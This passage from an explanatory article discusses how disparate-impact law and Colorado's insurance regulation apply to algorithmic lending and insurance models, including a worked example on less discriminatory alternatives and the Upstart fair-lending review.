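Colorado has not adopted the draft. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies instead, and has covered life, car and health insurers since October 2025. Insurers that use outside data must keep an inventory of their data and models, monitor them, and have a system designed to find and correct unfair discrimination. A company officer must sign an annual report confirming compliance or submit a plan to correct any shortcomings. Penalties range from fines to loss of the insurer's license.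 Although the statute lists religion and other attributes, the regulation requires these measures only for race.

The regulation also requires insurers to describe their quantitative tests and to have a system for correcting what the tests find. Five years after the statute, no rule yet requires or defines those tests. In October 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) waived the requirement to describe the tests for that year and said the Division expected later reports to comply. A version reissued in June 2026 extends the waiver until the state adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

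Customers can't easily fill the gap with lawsuits, because the documents that insurers give the regulator under this statute are confidential and nobody can use them as evidence in a private civil case.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A disparate impact claim in housing normally has three steps. The person complaining shows that a policy causes a disparity, the company shows that the policy serves a legitimate interest, and the policy is still unlawful if a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve that interest. LeadingAge's *HUD Restores Discriminatory Effects Fair Housing Rule* describes the 2013 housing rule in similar terms. The third step best answers the worry that a company could justify any model that predicts well, because another model may predict about as well with a smaller disparity.

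The small decision tree from the audit of Anna's lender had such an alternative. Ignoring payments to the piano teacher closed the gap between members and other applicants, with only four fewer correct predictions. But the change approves 60 more people, of whom 32 default. If the lender loses $5,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan, it loses $160,000 on the defaults and earns $28,000 on the other loans, a net loss of $132,000. The lender would therefore not consider the alternative equivalent, though a judge who looked at accuracy probably would.

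Upstart, an online lender whose model considered applicants' education, went through this kind of search publicly. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the loans Upstart offered hypothetical applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its lending model.

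The firm found that Black applicants had lower approval rates and looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. The review ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy, if any, a lender should have to give up for a less discriminatory model. The statutes don't specify an amount, and better software for finding alternatives won't resolve the disagreement.

### Should outcomes count?

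Business groups object first to the cost of compliance. A spokesman for American life insurers called Colorado's draft governance rules "extremely prescriptive" and saw little benefit for consumers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar complaint about the state's broader law, whose draft rules would take effect on January 1, 2027. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Both groups represent companies that would have to pay, but the request for an estimate is reasonable.

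A deeper objection is that groups differ in ways that matter to a legitimate decision. If a congregation's members have lower incomes, a lender using an accurate model of repayment will refuse more of them. A rule that treated every gap as discrimination would prohibit using that model. Executive Order 14281 overstates the law when it claims that disparate impact comes close to such a rule by creating a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination". A company can justify a gap, and the 2015 ruling requires proof of what caused it. Still, defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that would win.

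That expense could push companies toward quotas. The easiest way to avoid a claim is to approve every group at the same rate, which makes predictions less accurate when the groups' true default rates differ. Equalizing rates this way may also be illegal. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. A lender that compares models before using any is in a better position than a city that discards results people have already earned, but the legal boundary is unsettled.

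On the other side, the attorneys general argue that looking at effects can expose both well-disguised intentional discrimination and unconscious prejudice. A stronger argument for models is that an effect test can reveal when a reconstructed trait has influenced outcomes, even if nobody meant to use the trait or can find it inside the model. The test also gives companies a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, which they may otherwise never do, even when the cost is small.

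Effect tests miss some cases too. The second decision tree in the audit treated people with and without credit records in opposite ways, and the effects canceled out overall. Effect tests also require knowing, at least roughly, who belongs to which group. The method in Colorado's draft could estimate race from names and addresses, but not Anna's religion, so even a state that still enforces the effect test might never notice the gap.
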